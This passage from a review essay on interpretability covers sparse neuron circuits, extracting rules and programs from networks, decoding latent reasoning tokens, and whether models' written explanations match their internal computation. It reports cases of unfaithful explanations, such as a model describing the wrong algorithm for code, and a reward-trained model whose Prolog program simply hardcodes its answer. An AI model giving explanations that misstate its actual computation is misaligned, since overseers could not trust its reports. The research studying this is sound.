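An alternative to sparse training is to look for circuits in the neurons of ordinary language models. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* reports that these neurons give circuits as sparse as those made of sparse autoencoder features, with no additional training. The result challenges the belief that led researchers to use autoencoders, which was that ordinary neurons are too tangled to serve as the parts of a circuit. On a standard test of subject-verb agreement, about 100 neurons were enough to control the model's behaviour.

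Another task required the model to go from a city to its state and then to the state's capital. The paper found small groups of neurons for particular steps, such as the step from city to state, and changed the model's answer by altering their activations. A checker of reasoning traces needs this kind of evidence about intermediate steps, not just the output.

If dense models already have circuits of this size, sparse training is harder to justify. But matching sparse autoencoders may not be a high standard. Gao and colleagues note that earlier circuits made of autoencoder features needed thousands of nodes and hundreds of thousands of edges to explain a model's behaviour. With dense weights, 100 neurons could also have up to 4,950 connected pairs to examine. The string-closing circuit has nine edges, though the tasks and models are too different for a direct comparison.

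The neurons in a sparse circuit do not necessarily have single meanings. The test of individual weights found almost no reliable descriptions in dense models. This suggests that the basic parts of dense models are still hard to label, although the test did not examine neurons.

The commenter who proposed the adversary suspected that the neuron circuits might have the same fault as the pruned ones, but had not checked. They may do better because the neuron study ranks neurons by gradients instead of training masks to minimize the loss. Drori expects circuits found by attribution to be more faithful for roughly this reason, and would like someone to look for new prompts on which such circuits wrongly predict the model's behaviour.

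## Networks trained to be rewritten as rules or programs

Some researchers design and train networks that they can later rewrite as rules or code, because anyone can run a program on thousands of new inputs and compare its outputs with the network's. With a circuit diagram, a person has to work out the prediction for each new input.

*Improving Interpretability and Accuracy in Neuro-Symbolic Rule Extraction Using Class-Specific Sparse Filters* (Padalkar, Lee and colleagues, 2025) uses fidelity, the usual measure of agreement between extracted rules and the network. Fidelity is the share of test inputs on which the two give the same output, whether or not that output is correct. Suppose a network sorts 100 images into two classes and gets 90 right. The table compares three programs that someone might extract from it.

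| Program | Both right | Only network right | Only program right | Both wrong | Program's accuracy | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 90% | 100% |
| B | 80 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 90% | 80% |
| C | 90 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 100% | 90% |

Programs A and B are equally accurate, but only A makes the same mistakes as the network. Program C is the most accurate of the three, but reading it would not reveal any of the ten images that the network gets wrong.

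The program's accuracy matters most when it replaces the network, but its fidelity matters more when it serves as an explanation of a network that stays in use. Even perfect fidelity does not guarantee faithfulness, because fidelity compares only outputs, not the steps that produce them.

### Code from the Discrete Transformer

*Weights to Code* (Zhang, Bi and colleagues, 2026) introduces the Discrete Transformer, a small transformer designed for this kind of extraction. It keeps a list of separate numbers, V0, V1 and so on, instead of one running state in which features can overlap. Each part of the network appends its result to the list. An attention head can only copy a number from one position to another. All nonlinear arithmetic happens in tiny subnetworks that usually read two numbers and produce one. The final output is a weighted sum of the list.

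Each part must select which numbers to read. A hard choice has the same gradient problem as rounding, so training starts with blends and gradually turns them into hard choices. Suppose three candidate inputs have scores of 2, 1 and 0. Softmax at a temperature of 10 gives them weights of 0.37, 0.33 and 0.30, so the part reads a mixture of all three. At a temperature of 0.1, the first weight is above 0.9999. Zhang and colleagues lower the temperature from 10 to 0.1 during training and add random noise to the scores so that the network tries different inputs. They also shift gradually from softmax to sparsemax, which would give weights of exactly 1, 0 and 0 in this example by the end of training.

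They also measured how well the network would do if every part read only its top candidate. This version caught up with the blended one only after the training loss had fallen. A low training loss halfway through training therefore does not mean a readable program exists yet.

After training, Zhang and colleagues test whether each attention head copies from a fixed distance back, or copies the largest or smallest value within a window. They accept a hypothesis if it fits the head's behaviour at a large enough share of positions. Some heads fit neither. In one task, tracing the connections showed, without an ablation, that no later part of the network used the output of such a head, so it could not have affected the answer.

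For the arithmetic, they use symbolic regression, an automatic search for a short formula that fits recorded inputs and outputs. They then assemble the code by working backwards from the output, ignoring variables with very small output weights.

One task is to keep a running total modulo 3, the remainder after division by 3. If s is the sum of the old remainder and the next number, the published program is approximately

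V3 = 1.25/(s + 0.59) + 1.05/(s − 2.53) − 1.69

output = 0.155s − 0.53 · V3

| Sum s | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program's output | −0.01 | 1.00 | 2.00 | −0.01 | 0.99 |
| Correct remainder | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 |

After rounding, the program is right for every sum that can occur. But few readers would recognize its two fractions as a remainder. The search produced them because it only had to fit five values. The formula also grows without limit as s approaches 2.53, whereas the subnetwork always returns a finite number, so the two must differ between whole numbers. This never affects the answer, but it shows that code can match a network on every permitted input without reproducing its arithmetic.

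Other programs are much easier to read. The code for the parity of two bits a and b, for example, simplifies to a + b − 2ab, which is exactly correct.

Two programs can also be equally exact and use different steps. For a simulated spring with inputs x and positions y, the network usually learns

yₜ = yₜ₋₁ − yₜ₋₂ + xₜ

When Zhang and colleagues blocked its access to the two latest positions, it learned

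yₜ = −yₜ₋₃ + xₜ + xₜ₋₁

If the last three positions were 2, 5 and 7 and the last two inputs were 4 and 1, both formulas give 3. In this design, the connections show which earlier values each part of the network takes as input, so they can determine which formula the network uses even though comparing outputs cannot.

Zhang and colleagues tested the Discrete Transformer on 29 tasks, 24 of which have whole-number answers. The programs extracted from it were perfect on 20 of these 24, compared with 21 for MIPS, an earlier method that extracts programs from recurrent networks. On the other four, the Discrete Transformer's programs scored 99 per cent on binary addition, 98 per cent on balanced parentheses, 67 per cent on dividing binary numbers by 3 and 2 per cent on simulating magnetic motion. The remaining five tasks involve continuous quantities, such as the height of a falling object. MIPS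 cannot handle these tasks, while the Discrete Transformer's programs had typical errors below 0.01.

The error figures that the paper presents as a measure of fidelity seem to compare the programs with the correct answers rather than with the networks. On the division task, the network's mean squared error is 0.220, and the square root of that, 0.469, is exactly the error reported for the program. The figures for magnetic motion match in the same way. So the networks had failed to learn these tasks, and the extraction may have copied their failures accurately. The equal errors do not prove that it did, since a program and a network can be wrong by the same amount on different inputs. The choice of comparison hardly matters for the successful tasks, because a program and a network that are always right must agree.

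The success rate would probably be lower on an unselected set of tasks, because Zhang and colleagues left out tasks whose rules their formula search could not express, such as recognizing palindromes. They used sequences of ten numbers and networks with one or two layers. Larger networks produced longer programs. With four layers, the code for adding two numbers was 78 lines long because several heads copied the same value. An L1 penalty on the output weights shortened it to 22 lines.

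### Transformer Programs and what a gate gives up

The earlier Transformer Programs of Friedman, Wettig and Chen (2023) need no formula search. Their variables mostly take values from a finite set. Each attention head has a yes-or-no table that determines which values match, and each small subnetwork is equivalent to a lookup table. Converting the network into code means writing out these tables, so the code should match the network by construction.

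Lai-Dang, Kang and Son (2025), in *Adaptive Transformer Programs*, relaxed this design to make it more accurate. They combine the yes-or-no attention with continuous scores:

A = g · A_match + (1 − g) · A_score

A small network computes the gate g for each input. Suppose the table selects the third of three words, so A_match is (0, 0, 1), and the scores are (0.2, 0.7, 0.1). With g at 0.4, the result is (0.12, 0.42, 0.46) and the third word still has the most weight. With g at 0.3, it is (0.14, 0.49, 0.37) and the second word has the most. Someone who reads only the table would wrongly pick the third word in the second case. The original tables were easy to check because a short list of matches determined where each head attends, and this method loses that property.

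On a task that orders letters by how often they occur, accuracy rose from 76.4 to 80.8 per cent and the program shrank from 1,334 lines to 894. The gain in accuracy depends on the mixed attention, because accuracy was 75.0 per cent with the other improvements alone.

Lai-Dang and colleagues also classified articles from AG News, the collection Liu used. Their network reached 90.0 per cent accuracy, compared with 89.1 per cent for a standard transformer and about 50 per cent for Liu's network. Lai-Dang's network received up to 64 words of each article and started from pretrained word vectors, so the comparison does not test Liu's losses. The result still makes it less likely that readable steps required accuracy as low as Liu's. The program has 1,790 lines, and Lai-Dang and colleagues acknowledge that the complexity of such programs can make them hard for people to understand.

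### Image filters that switch on or off

Rule extraction is harder for photographs because individual pixels have no useful meaning. Padalkar and colleagues therefore write rules about the filters of VGG16, an image network. A filter is a small pattern detector that the network applies across the whole image. Their software records how strongly each filter in the last filter layer responds overall and converts that value to 0 or 1. A rule-learning program then looks for rules such as "kitchen if filter 38 is on and filter 145 is off", and these rules replace the layers after that one.

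Rounding filters that ordinary training has tuned to continuous values loses information. An earlier method, described by Kasioumis, Townsend and Inakoshi in *Elite BackProp*, trains a few filters to respond strongly to each class, but does not push their values towards 0 or 1. Padalkar and colleagues add a loss that does. For a filter with strength n, they compute

a = σ(n − t), where t = 0.6 × mean + 0.7 × standard deviation

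If the filter's strength over the training images has a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 4, the threshold t is 8.8. A strength of 12 then gives a = 0.96 and a strength of 6 gives a = 0.06, so rounding a to 0 or 1 changes it little. The loss is the cross-entropy between a and a target, which is 1 if the filter belongs to the image's class and 0 otherwise. Most classes have 5 or 20 filters of their own, depending on the dataset.

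The table gives averages over seven datasets. Rule-set size is the total number of conditions in the rules, and the network's accuracy is measured with its original final layers.

| Training method | Rule accuracy (%) | Rule-set size | Network accuracy (%) | Fidelity (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elite BackProp | 78 | 36 | 90 | 80 |
| New loss, filters assigned at random | 87 | 17 | 90 | 87 |
| New loss without the classification loss | 79 | 14 | 26 | 24 |

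These figures support the paper's main claims. On average, the new loss makes the rule sets 53 per cent smaller and raises their accuracy by 9 percentage points, to within 3 points of the networks'. The results vary widely between datasets, though. On the four datasets with two or three kinds of scene, the rules were slightly more accurate than the networks. With ten kinds of indoor scene, the rules were 61 per cent accurate, against 69 per cent for the network. Their fidelity was 63 per cent, so they would be wrong about the network's output for more than a third of the images.

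The last row is a real case of high accuracy with low fidelity. Without the ordinary classification loss, the network's final layers never learned to classify the scenes, so its predictions were at chance level. The rules bypass those layers and use the filters' outputs directly, and they were still right 79 per cent of the time. They could be used as a classifier, but they explain almost nothing about the network's predictions.

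Other researchers avoid this gap by rounding the network's weights before they test it. In *Neural-based classification rule learning for sequential data* (2023), weights can lie anywhere between 0 and 1 during training but are exactly 0 or 1 during testing, so the tested network is already a rule. *Learning Accurate and Interpretable Decision Rule Sets from Neural Networks* (2021) penalizes complexity, measured as the number of rules plus the total number of conditions in them, so three rules with two conditions each would have a complexity of 9. Such rules are easy to read if their conditions concern inputs with known meanings, such as the letters in a sequence, but someone must first name any filter that appears in a condition, such as filter 145.

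### How a filter gets its name

The software takes the names from images in which every pixel has an object label. Padalkar, Wang and Gupta (2024) introduced this labelling step in *NeSyFOLD*. The step finds where in the images the filter responds most and compares that region with the region of each object. The survey *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) describes the score for this comparison as intersection over union, the area the two regions share divided by the area they cover together.

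Suppose a filter responds to a region of 100 pixels. A cabinet covers 120 pixels, 55 of them inside that region, so its score is 55/(100 + 120 − 55) = 0.33. A wall covers 400 pixels, 30 of them inside the region, so its score is 30/470 = 0.06. The filter would get the name "cabinet", even though the cabinet and the filter's region share only a third of their combined area. Some filters get a compound name, such as "wall3_cabinet2", where the numbers only distinguish filters with similar names.

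The name can be wrong because the best match on the list may not be what the filter detects. A filter that responds to dark wood would also be named "cabinet" if the list contained objects but no materials.

The training loss adds to this risk. A filter's target depends only on the class of the image, so the loss rewards a bathroom filter for responding to anything that distinguishes bathrooms. The filter may well respond to toilets, which most bathrooms contain, but it could also respond to tiles or mirrors. Like Liu's purity loss, this loss ties symbols to output labels and not to human concepts. Randomly assigned filters worked best on average, which fits this account because the class determines a filter's role before the filter has learned any particular object.

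A filter's name also describes where it responds, but the rule uses the filter's total strength. Padalkar and colleagues measure strength as the square root of the sum of squared responses over all positions. A filter with a response of 10 at only one position has a strength of 10, and so does a filter with a response of 1 at 100 positions. A filter named "toilet" could therefore switch on because of many weak responses, even if the image contains no toilet.

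To check what the filters had learned, Padalkar and colleagues looked at the three images that most activated the main filter for each of three classes. They saw responses to toilets and sinks for one class, beds for another, and stoves and cabinets for the third. This makes the names plausible, but the top three images may not be typical of all those that activate a filter. *Training Interpretable Convolutional Neural Networks by Differentiating Class-specific Filters* (2020) used a stronger test, disabling the filters associated with a class and recording how the predictions changed. This can confirm that a filter is linked to the class "bathroom", but not that the name "toilet" fits it. Testing the name would require removing the toilet from a photograph, leaving the rest unchanged, and checking whether the filter stops activating.

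### Valid steps and misread symbols

Padalkar and colleagues can print a justification for each classification, listing the rules and filters that led to it. Every step can be valid even if the "toilet" filter has responded to a mirror. Checking a trace therefore means checking both that each step follows from the previous ones and that the symbols at the start describe the input correctly.

*SCOPE* (Zhou and Li, 2026) describes a theorem prover in which a language model with 135 million parameters chooses one operation at a time from a fixed list, together with its arguments. An exact calculation program carries out and checks each operation. Another program turns the sequence into a proof for Lean, software that accepts a proof only if every step follows.

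In one of their problems, the system has to prove that

v² + 2u² + 2w² + z² − 2yv + y² + 2x² + 4v − 12u − 4w − 4z − 4y − 8x + 57 ≥ −7

Adding 7 to both sides changes the constant on the left to 64 and the right side to 0. The system then removes one squared term at a time.

| Term removed | Constant left |
|---|---|
| (−v + y − 2)² | 60 |
| 2(w − 1)² | 58 |
| 2(u − 3)² | 40 |
| (z − 2)² | 36 |
| 2(x − 2)² | 28 |

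Only 28 is left at the end. Squares are never negative, so the left side is at least 28 and the inequality holds.

SCOPE proved 191 of 218 test problems. An earlier version proved only 117, and in all 101 failures its first mistake was in the last step. Zhou and Li traced most of these failures to the model receiving the calculation program's results one step late. In 55 of the failures, the model had given its wrong choice a probability of at least 0.9, but Lean rejected the proofs. The test problems all came from three generated families. On problems from a public library that the system could grade, the success rate was 60 per cent.

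The list of operations is a complete record of how the proof was built, but it does not show why the model chose each operation. This hardly matters for a proof, because Lean checks the result independently.

Lean checks only the statement it is given. SCOPE's problems are given as numbers in fixed fields, so the model has no text to misread. The expression above has a minimum of 21. If a textbook exercise was to decide whether it is always at least 30, and someone entered −7 by mistake, Lean would certify the proof even though the correct answer to the exercise is no.

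*CPUNeSy* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) studies systems that must read text, such as contracts and medical records. A language model translates the text into facts and rules, and an ordinary program derives the answer from them. Suppose a contract ends on written notice only, and the tenant gave notice by telephone. If the model records "written notice given", the program will validly derive the false conclusion that the contract has ended. This is similar to a reasoning shortcut that applies a correct rule to misread digits. The same weakness affects language models that write Prolog, a logic programming language, for a solver to run.

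CPUNeSy limits what the model may write. The model can propose "written notice given", but not "contract ended", because only a rule may produce that conclusion. This stops the model from inserting the answer as a fact, but the model can still misread the telephone call. For contracts, the system therefore reads the text twice, uses a language model to check the facts against the source, and withholds the answer if the readings disagree.

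Li and colleagues tested these parts separately. Most of the gain in accuracy came from letting a program derive the answer, while the checks on reading mainly made the system withhold doubtful answers. On a set of contract questions, the source check removed only a quarter of the wrong answers on which two readings by a DeepSeek model had agreed. The system's formal guarantee assumes that the source check is reliable, which Li and colleagues acknowledge they have not established for natural language. The model that checks the facts may misread the text in the same way as the model that wrote them.

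Repeated reading cannot remove such shared errors. Suppose a model always misreads 5 per cent of yes-or-no questions and, on each reading, makes random mistakes on 10 per cent of the others. A single reading gets 14.5 per cent of all questions wrong. Requiring two readings to agree reduces this to about 6 per cent and leaves 17 per cent unanswered. Requiring more readings to agree leaves more questions unanswered, but the share of wrong answers never falls below 5 per cent.

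## Step-by-step traces in language models

Most language models that solve a problem in several steps write the steps in ordinary words, without a fixed list of facts or operations. This is slow because the model has to run once for every token. Latent reasoning saves time by leaving out the words. The model feeds its last hidden state, which is a vector, directly back in as its next input instead of first turning it into a token. *Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning* (2026) describes a version in which the model does this a fixed number of times and then writes the answer. The training loss covers only the visible answer, so nothing directly controls what the vectors contain. A person also cannot check a vector of 2,048 numbers the way they can check a written step such as "10 × 3 = 30".

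### Sparse features inside the loop

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Dense States*, try to make these vectors easier to inspect with a system called LSTR. They compute each latent step with a transcoder, which other researchers had used only to describe finished networks. If h is the model's current hidden state, the next input vector is

W_skip h + W_dec s + b, where s = Top-k(ReLU(W_enc(h − μ) + c))

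Here μ is an average hidden state, b and c are learned constants, and s lists the activations of 32,768 features. Top-k keeps the 128 largest activations, or 0.4 per cent of them. The first term, the skip path, is linear and bypasses the features.

LSTR learns from written solutions. Wang and colleagues cut each solution into groups of r tokens, add up the token vectors in each group and divide by √r. The results are the targets for the latent steps, so with r = 2 a solution of 26 tokens becomes 13 steps. The model also learns to predict a random token from the next group. The table compares LSTR with written reasoning and with CoLaR, a dense latent model that compresses solutions in the same way. All of them start from the same language model, with about a billion parameters. The last column is an average over four sets of school mathematics problems, including GSM8K-Aug.

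| Method | Steps per problem, GSM8K-Aug | Accuracy, GSM8K-Aug (%) | Average accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written reasoning | 25.6 | 49.4 | 53.6 |
| CoLaR, r = 2 | 12.7 | 40.1 | 48.8 |
| LSTR, r = 2 | 13.2 | 40.2 | 48.4 |
| LSTR trained without the skip path, r = 2 | 13.1 | 35.3 | 47.3 |
| LSTR trained without the features, r = 2 | 13.4 | 34.2 | 43.9 |
| CoLaR, r = 5 | 5.6 | 26.8 | 41.7 |
| LSTR, r = 5 | 5.7 | 29.5 | 43.3 |

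Sparse latent reasoning is as accurate as dense latent reasoning, or slightly less so, but both are less accurate than written reasoning, especially on harder problems. On the MATH benchmark, a model with 7 billion parameters solved 35.2 per cent of problems with written reasoning, 16.5 per cent with CoLaR (dense) and 15.9 per cent with LSTR (sparse). LSTR takes about 141 milliseconds per GSM8K-Aug problem, compared with 237 for written reasoning and 114 for CoLaR.

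The sparse trace is also long. With 128 active features at each of 13 steps, a reader would have to interpret almost 1,700 feature values instead of about 26 written tokens. Wang and colleagues label features by comparing them with word vectors, a method they call a weak probe, and they leave open what the features mean.

### Deleting features and exchanging steps

Wang and colleagues deleted some of the features at every step and found that the most active ones affect the answer. Deleting the single most active feature lowered accuracy on GSM8K-Aug by 4.6 percentage points, and deleting the ten most active lowered it by 16.5. Deleting ten of the active features at random lowered it by only 0.7.

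A second test complicates this result. When Wang and colleagues switched off the whole sparse path in the trained model, accuracy fell by only 5 points, from 40.2 to 35.2 per cent. Deleting ten features lowered accuracy more than three times as much as deleting all 128, and the paper does not explain why.

One possible reason is that the training loss includes a term that trains the skip path to predict the next vector by itself. The skip path alone therefore gives a usable approximation, and the features correct the remaining error. Suppose one coordinate of the target is 12, the skip path gives 10, and two features add 8 and −6. Removing both features leaves 10, which is off by 2, but removing only the larger one leaves 4, which is off by 8. If LSTR works this way, much of the 16.5-point drop comes from removing some features while keeping others that offset them, and the 5-point drop is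 a better estimate of how much the model relies on its features.

The skip path is a bypass like the one in Liu's news classifier. Masking it reduced accuracy to 0.3 per cent, which confirms that it carries most of the information for the next step. The version trained without a skip path may be more useful to a checker, since every latent step has to pass through the features and average accuracy is only 1.1 points lower. Wang and colleagues did not report deleting features in this version. Even without the skip path, the model can attend to the question when it generates its answer.

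Wang and colleagues also deleted the ten largest coordinates of CoLaR's vectors. Accuracy fell by 3 points, and they concluded that dense reasoning spreads its computation more widely. But a coordinate is only one of a vector's 2,048 numbers, whereas removing a feature can change all of them. A fairer comparison would remove equally large parts of the two models' vectors.

Deletion can also wrongly suggest that latent vectors hold the reasoning. *CALR* (2026) tested a latent model whose accuracy fell from 0.43 to 0.01 when its latent vectors were missing or random. But accuracy was 0.42 with vectors taken from a different problem, and 0.43 with the same constant vector for every problem. The model needed suitable vectors in those positions, but they did not have to be specific to the problem. LSTR has not been tested this way. Exchanging its active features between two problems would show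 whether they carry information about the problem or only keep the loop running.

Discrete symbols can have the opposite problem of being readable but barely affecting the answer. *Why Struggle with Continuous Latents?* (2026) turns a written chain of thought into an image, encodes the image and rounds the result to entries in a codebook. Training also allows the symbols to be decoded into readable text. *CALR* tested a similar discrete reasoner, which may be a version of the same system. Its accuracy was about 0.53 whether it used its own symbols, another problem's symbols or a constant symbol. Accuracy was 0.52 with random symbols and 0.51 with none. The model's answers came almost entirely from the question, so even a perfect decoding of the symbols would have told a reader very little about how it reached them.

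Models that reason about images have shown similar behaviour. *What's Holding Back Latent Visual Reasoning?* (2026) replaced the latent tokens of four models with uninformative ones. For each model, at least one kind of replacement left accuracy roughly unchanged, so the model did not need its own latent tokens to reach about the same accuracy.

### Decoding steps from ordinary latent models

A latent trace is therefore worth decoding only if the model uses it. Dilgren and Wiegreffe (2026), in *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?*, first checked whether models do. They applied each of two methods, Coconut and CODI, to GPT-2 Small and Llama-3.2-1B, with six latent tokens and no objective for purity or sparsity. Coconut starts from a model that writes its steps and gradually replaces those steps with latent tokens. CODI trains a model that writes its steps together with a latent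 model, and makes a hidden state of the latent model match the corresponding one in the model that writes.

Researchers cut the latent reasoning short after zero to five of its six tokens and forced the model to answer. On two sets of logic puzzles, the latent models almost always gave the same answer with no latent tokens as with all six. Models that wrote out their steps needed 47 to 98 per cent of them. The latent models evidently do not need latent tokens to get the answers, although earlier work had suggested that such models solve these puzzles by exploring many paths in parallel.

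Training seems to explain the high scores of latent reasoning models. Dilgren and Wiegreffe used the same data to train models that could answer directly, write their steps or use latent tokens. On the logic puzzles, latent reasoning was never more than 0.3 points better than answering directly.

On GSM8K-Aug, stopping early did change the answers, so Dilgren and Wiegreffe decoded traces only for this dataset. Even here, among the models that could answer in all three ways, latent reasoning beat direct answers by 5.9 points in only one of the four combinations of method and base model. In the other three, it ranged from 0.9 points better to 2.4 points worse.

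To read a latent token, they compared its vector with the vectors the model uses to output words and listed the ten closest matches. One problem says that Carmen takes 10 minutes for a crossword and 5 for a sudoku, and asks how long 3 crosswords and 8 sudokus take. At one position the list contained 3 and 10, and at the next the top entry was 30. Later positions had 5 and 8, then 40, and finally 70. These are the numbers in the expected solution:

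10 × 3 = 30, 5 × 8 = 40, 30 + 40 = 70

The first decoding method, backtracking, starts from a known solution and works backwards from the answer, checking that the numbers used in each step occur somewhere before that step's result. It ignores the operators, which the models rarely encode. For Coconut with GPT-2, it found a valid solution in 65 per cent of the correctly answered problems, or 93 per cent if numbers from the question also counted as available. The other three models reached 65 to 71 per cent with the question's numbers but 8 to 17 per cent without them. These three models mostly encode results and leave out the numbers used to compute them.

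The higher figures therefore partly result from the rules. In a one-step problem, if both numbers are in the question and the answer is right, the search succeeds without finding anything in the latent tokens. As a control, Dilgren and Wiegreffe searched for solutions to five other problems with the same number of steps and found at least one of them only 2 to 8 per cent of the time. But a solution to another problem usually ends in a different answer, and if the search rejects it for that reason, the middle steps are never checked. Searching for wrong solutions that end in the right answer would be a stricter control.

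Backtracking also found a correct solution in 24 to 36 per cent of the problems that the models got wrong. In these cases, the models encoded an incorrect solution more strongly. Finding the right numbers in the latent tokens therefore does not guarantee that the model used them.

### Checking a decoded step with a changed question

The second method, forward chaining, works without a known solution. It takes the highest-ranked whole number at each latent position as the result of a step and lists the calculations that could have produced it. In Carmen's problem, 40 could be 5 × 8, but it could also be 30 + 10, since 30 is an earlier result and 10 is in the question.

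To choose between them, Dilgren and Wiegreffe change a number in the question and run the model again. If Carmen solves 9 sudokus, 5 × 9 is 45 while 30 + 10 is still 40, so a latent token that changes to 45 supports the multiplication. They try three such changes for each step, then connect the verified steps backwards from the answer. They use 460 problems in which no number repeats, so that it is clear which number to change.

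For Coconut with GPT-2, this produced a verified trace for 93 per cent of correct answers when one successful change per step was enough, and for 67 per cent when all three changes had to succeed. The lower figure is more reliable, because the method tries one candidate after another and a wrong candidate is more likely to pass a lenient test. Switching Coconut to the larger base model reduced the share by up to 49 percentage points. With CODI, the choice of base model changed the share by at most 8 points.

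Verified traces were much rarer for wrong answers, by up to 62 points for Coconut with GPT-2. Dilgren and Wiegreffe suggest that the model skips steps in these cases and is then more likely to miscalculate. The test may account for some of the difference, since it relies on correct arithmetic. If the model computes 5 × 8 as 42, the result may not match any simple calculation, in which case the step cannot pass. Longer problems also give more chances for both a mistake and a failed check. If each step independently passed 90 per cent of the time, a two-step trace would pass 81 per cent of the time and a six-step trace 53 per cent. Comparing right and wrong answers to problems of the same length would show how much of the gap is not due to length.

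The changed questions show that a latent number depends on the right numbers in the question, but not that the answer depends on the latent number. Dilgren and Wiegreffe do not claim that the model uses the traces they decode. They cite stronger evidence for one of their four models, CODI with Llama. In a 2025 post, Cywiński and colleagues replaced that model's latent states on three-step problems and confirmed that it needed the intermediate results.

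In *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought*, Li, Bai and colleagues (2026) intervened on individual latent steps and found that they act as stages with different functions, and that effects can pass between non-adjacent steps. Each step therefore does not necessarily build on the one before it.

These results weaken the case for a special objective, because ordinary latent models already encode readable steps in the problems where they need latent tokens. There is evidence that LSTR's features affect the answer, but not of what those features mean. The decoding study has good evidence of what the latent tokens mean, but less evidence that they affect the answer. LSTR's vectors might also be readable without the features, since their targets are sums of word vectors. According to Dilgren and Wiegreffe, CoLaR's designers found in one example that its dense vectors resembled the words of the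 expected solution.

The accuracy of CODI and LSTR cannot be compared directly because the training set-ups differ too much. With the same base model, CODI solved 56.0 per cent of GSM8K-Aug in Dilgren and Wiegreffe's tests, and LSTR solved 40.2 per cent in Wang and colleagues' tests. But written reasoning also scored 10 points higher in Dilgren and Wiegreffe's tests.

All of these models learned from correct written solutions, and Dilgren and Wiegreffe warn that this may be why the models' steps are readable. A model that learned latent reasoning without such solutions could use quite different steps, so it would be a better test of whether a sparsity or purity term is necessary.

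### A loss that ties words to a verifier

Written reasoning avoids the decoding problem, but the words may not match what the model has computed. Ananthula and Kumarappan (2026), in *Decodable but Not Faithful*, tried to connect the two with an extra loss. Their training examples contain a problem, a rationale in ordinary language and a short claim, such as "time O(n²)". A verifier, which is usually a program, supplies the correct label for the claim. The loss is

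L = L_LM + λ_claim L_claim + λ_cons L_cons

L_LM is the usual loss for predicting the next token, and L_claim trains the claim. For the consistency loss, L_cons, they average the hidden states over the tokens of the rationale, giving a vector z, and train a linear classifier to predict the verifier's label y from it. With the usual loss for classifiers, this is

L_cons = −log p(y | z)

The loss is low if the label can be read off the hidden states. The table gives the main result in each of five settings. The numbers measure different things, so they are comparable only within a row.

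| Setting | Verifier's label | Measure | With consistency loss (%) | Control (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial sequences | one of eight hidden categories | claim follows transplanted rationale states | 73–89 | 31 |
| Lean proofs | accepted or rejected | classifier follows the chosen text | 100 | 50–52 |
| Go positions | one of ten ranges for the chance of winning | classifier accuracy | 81.1 | 25.1 |
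| Computer code | 12 properties, such as running time | classifier accuracy | 98.6 | 28.6 |
| Fact checking | supported, refuted or not enough information | classifier follows new evidence | 46 | 34 |

The first row is the best evidence that the loss affects the computation. Ananthula and Kumarappan ran a two-layer model on one sequence and replaced its hidden states at the rationale with those from another sequence. After training with the consistency loss, the claim usually switched to match the replacement states. The claim switched only when they replaced the states after the first layer, because no layer follows the second to carry the information to the claim.

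The classifier results are harder to interpret. Ananthula and Kumarappan paired correct proofs in Lean, a proof checker, with rationales that called them wrong, and vice versa. A classifier trained on the rationale followed the rationale every time and agreed with the proof's label only 1 per cent of the time. It had learned to recognize the verdict stated in the rationale rather than to check the proof. This was probably easy, because the rationales came from a small stock of phrases for accepted and rejected proofs. The Go commentaries in this experiment also came from templates that used the engine's estimate of the chance of winning, so the text contained information about the label.

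Some of the controls may make the loss look more effective than it is. In the Go experiment, the model trained only on text scored 1.6 per cent, below the 10 per cent expected from guessing at random among ten ranges. Its classifier was never trained, so the score doesn't measure what the hidden states contained. A fair control would be to freeze the model and train a new classifier on its hidden states.

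In fact checking, a classifier given only the evidence was right 44 per cent of the time, while one given the whole sequence was right 99 per cent of the time. Ananthula and Kumarappan attribute the difference to shortcuts in the wording of the claim. But when they changed the evidence and kept the claim the same, the second classifier's output matched the new label 97 per cent of the time, which the claim's wording alone cannot explain. If the whole sequence included the printed label, the classifier could have copied it.

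### Correct states under the wrong words

In the code experiment, the model's explanations could differ greatly from its hidden states. For a selection sort program, the model correctly gave the running time as O(n²), meaning that the time grows with the square of the list's length. Its explanation, however, described computing "the sum of a list with a single pass" and gave the time as O(n). The explanations were fluent, but only about 18 per cent stated the right running time, which is worse than choosing at random among the three options.

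The consistency loss could still be almost zero because the classifier reads hidden states, not words. Attention also brings information from the preceding code into the state at each word of the explanation. Training could, for example, set one coordinate of every state to 1 when the code takes O(n²) time and to −1 when it takes O(n). The classifier would then always be right, even if the explanation described adding up a list. This is leakage in ordinary prose, because the states carry information that the words do not express.

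Another version of the experiment supports this account. The classifier's accuracy fell from 100 to about 70 per cent when it had to use the model's next-word probabilities instead of its hidden states. In a different version, the claims could draw on the code only through the explanation, and the classifier using hidden states was still perfectly accurate. Making information pass through the explanation's positions therefore does not ensure that it appears in the explanation's words.

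Ananthula and Kumarappan argue that no weighting of the loss can fix this. Raising λ_cons from 1 to 10,000 did not improve the explanations. The classifier was already almost perfect after the first pass through the data, so the larger weight multiplied a gradient close to zero. A pretrained GPT-2 did no better than one trained from scratch.

However, they had deliberately trained the model on code paired with mismatched explanations, so a model that learned this text perfectly would describe the wrong algorithm. Both control experiments used the same kind of data. The study shows that a model can have a near-perfect internal match and still write false explanations, and that the loss does not correct them. It did not test how often a model trained on accurate explanations would write false ones. Ananthula and Kumarappan acknowledge the design choice and propose rewarding the text the model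 actually writes.

### Rewards for writing Prolog

In *Training Language Models to Use Prolog as a Tool*, Mellgren, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2025) trained a language model with 3 billion parameters using rewards based on what it wrote. The model learned to solve school mathematics problems by writing some reasoning in English, followed by a Prolog program. The final answer came from running the program, so the model could not give an answer that its code did not produce. During training, the model wrote several responses to each problem and was updated to make those with higher rewards more likely.

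The simplest of the three reward suites mainly checks the result. A correct number earns 2 points, a wrong number 1, and code that gives no number 0.5. Prolog syntax and the required layout earn smaller rewards. With this suite and a prompt that asks for numbered steps, the model reached its highest accuracy, 89.9 per cent on 375 validation problems.

It did so with hardly any reasoning in Prolog. For a problem about how many cakes Louise still has to bake, the model worked through seven steps in English, arrived at 10 and then wrote a program whose only rule sets the answer to 10. The program faithfully records how Prolog produced the number, but all the reasoning that needs checking is in the English text.

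The second suite adds a reward for resembling a reference program. The third also rewards structure, measured by

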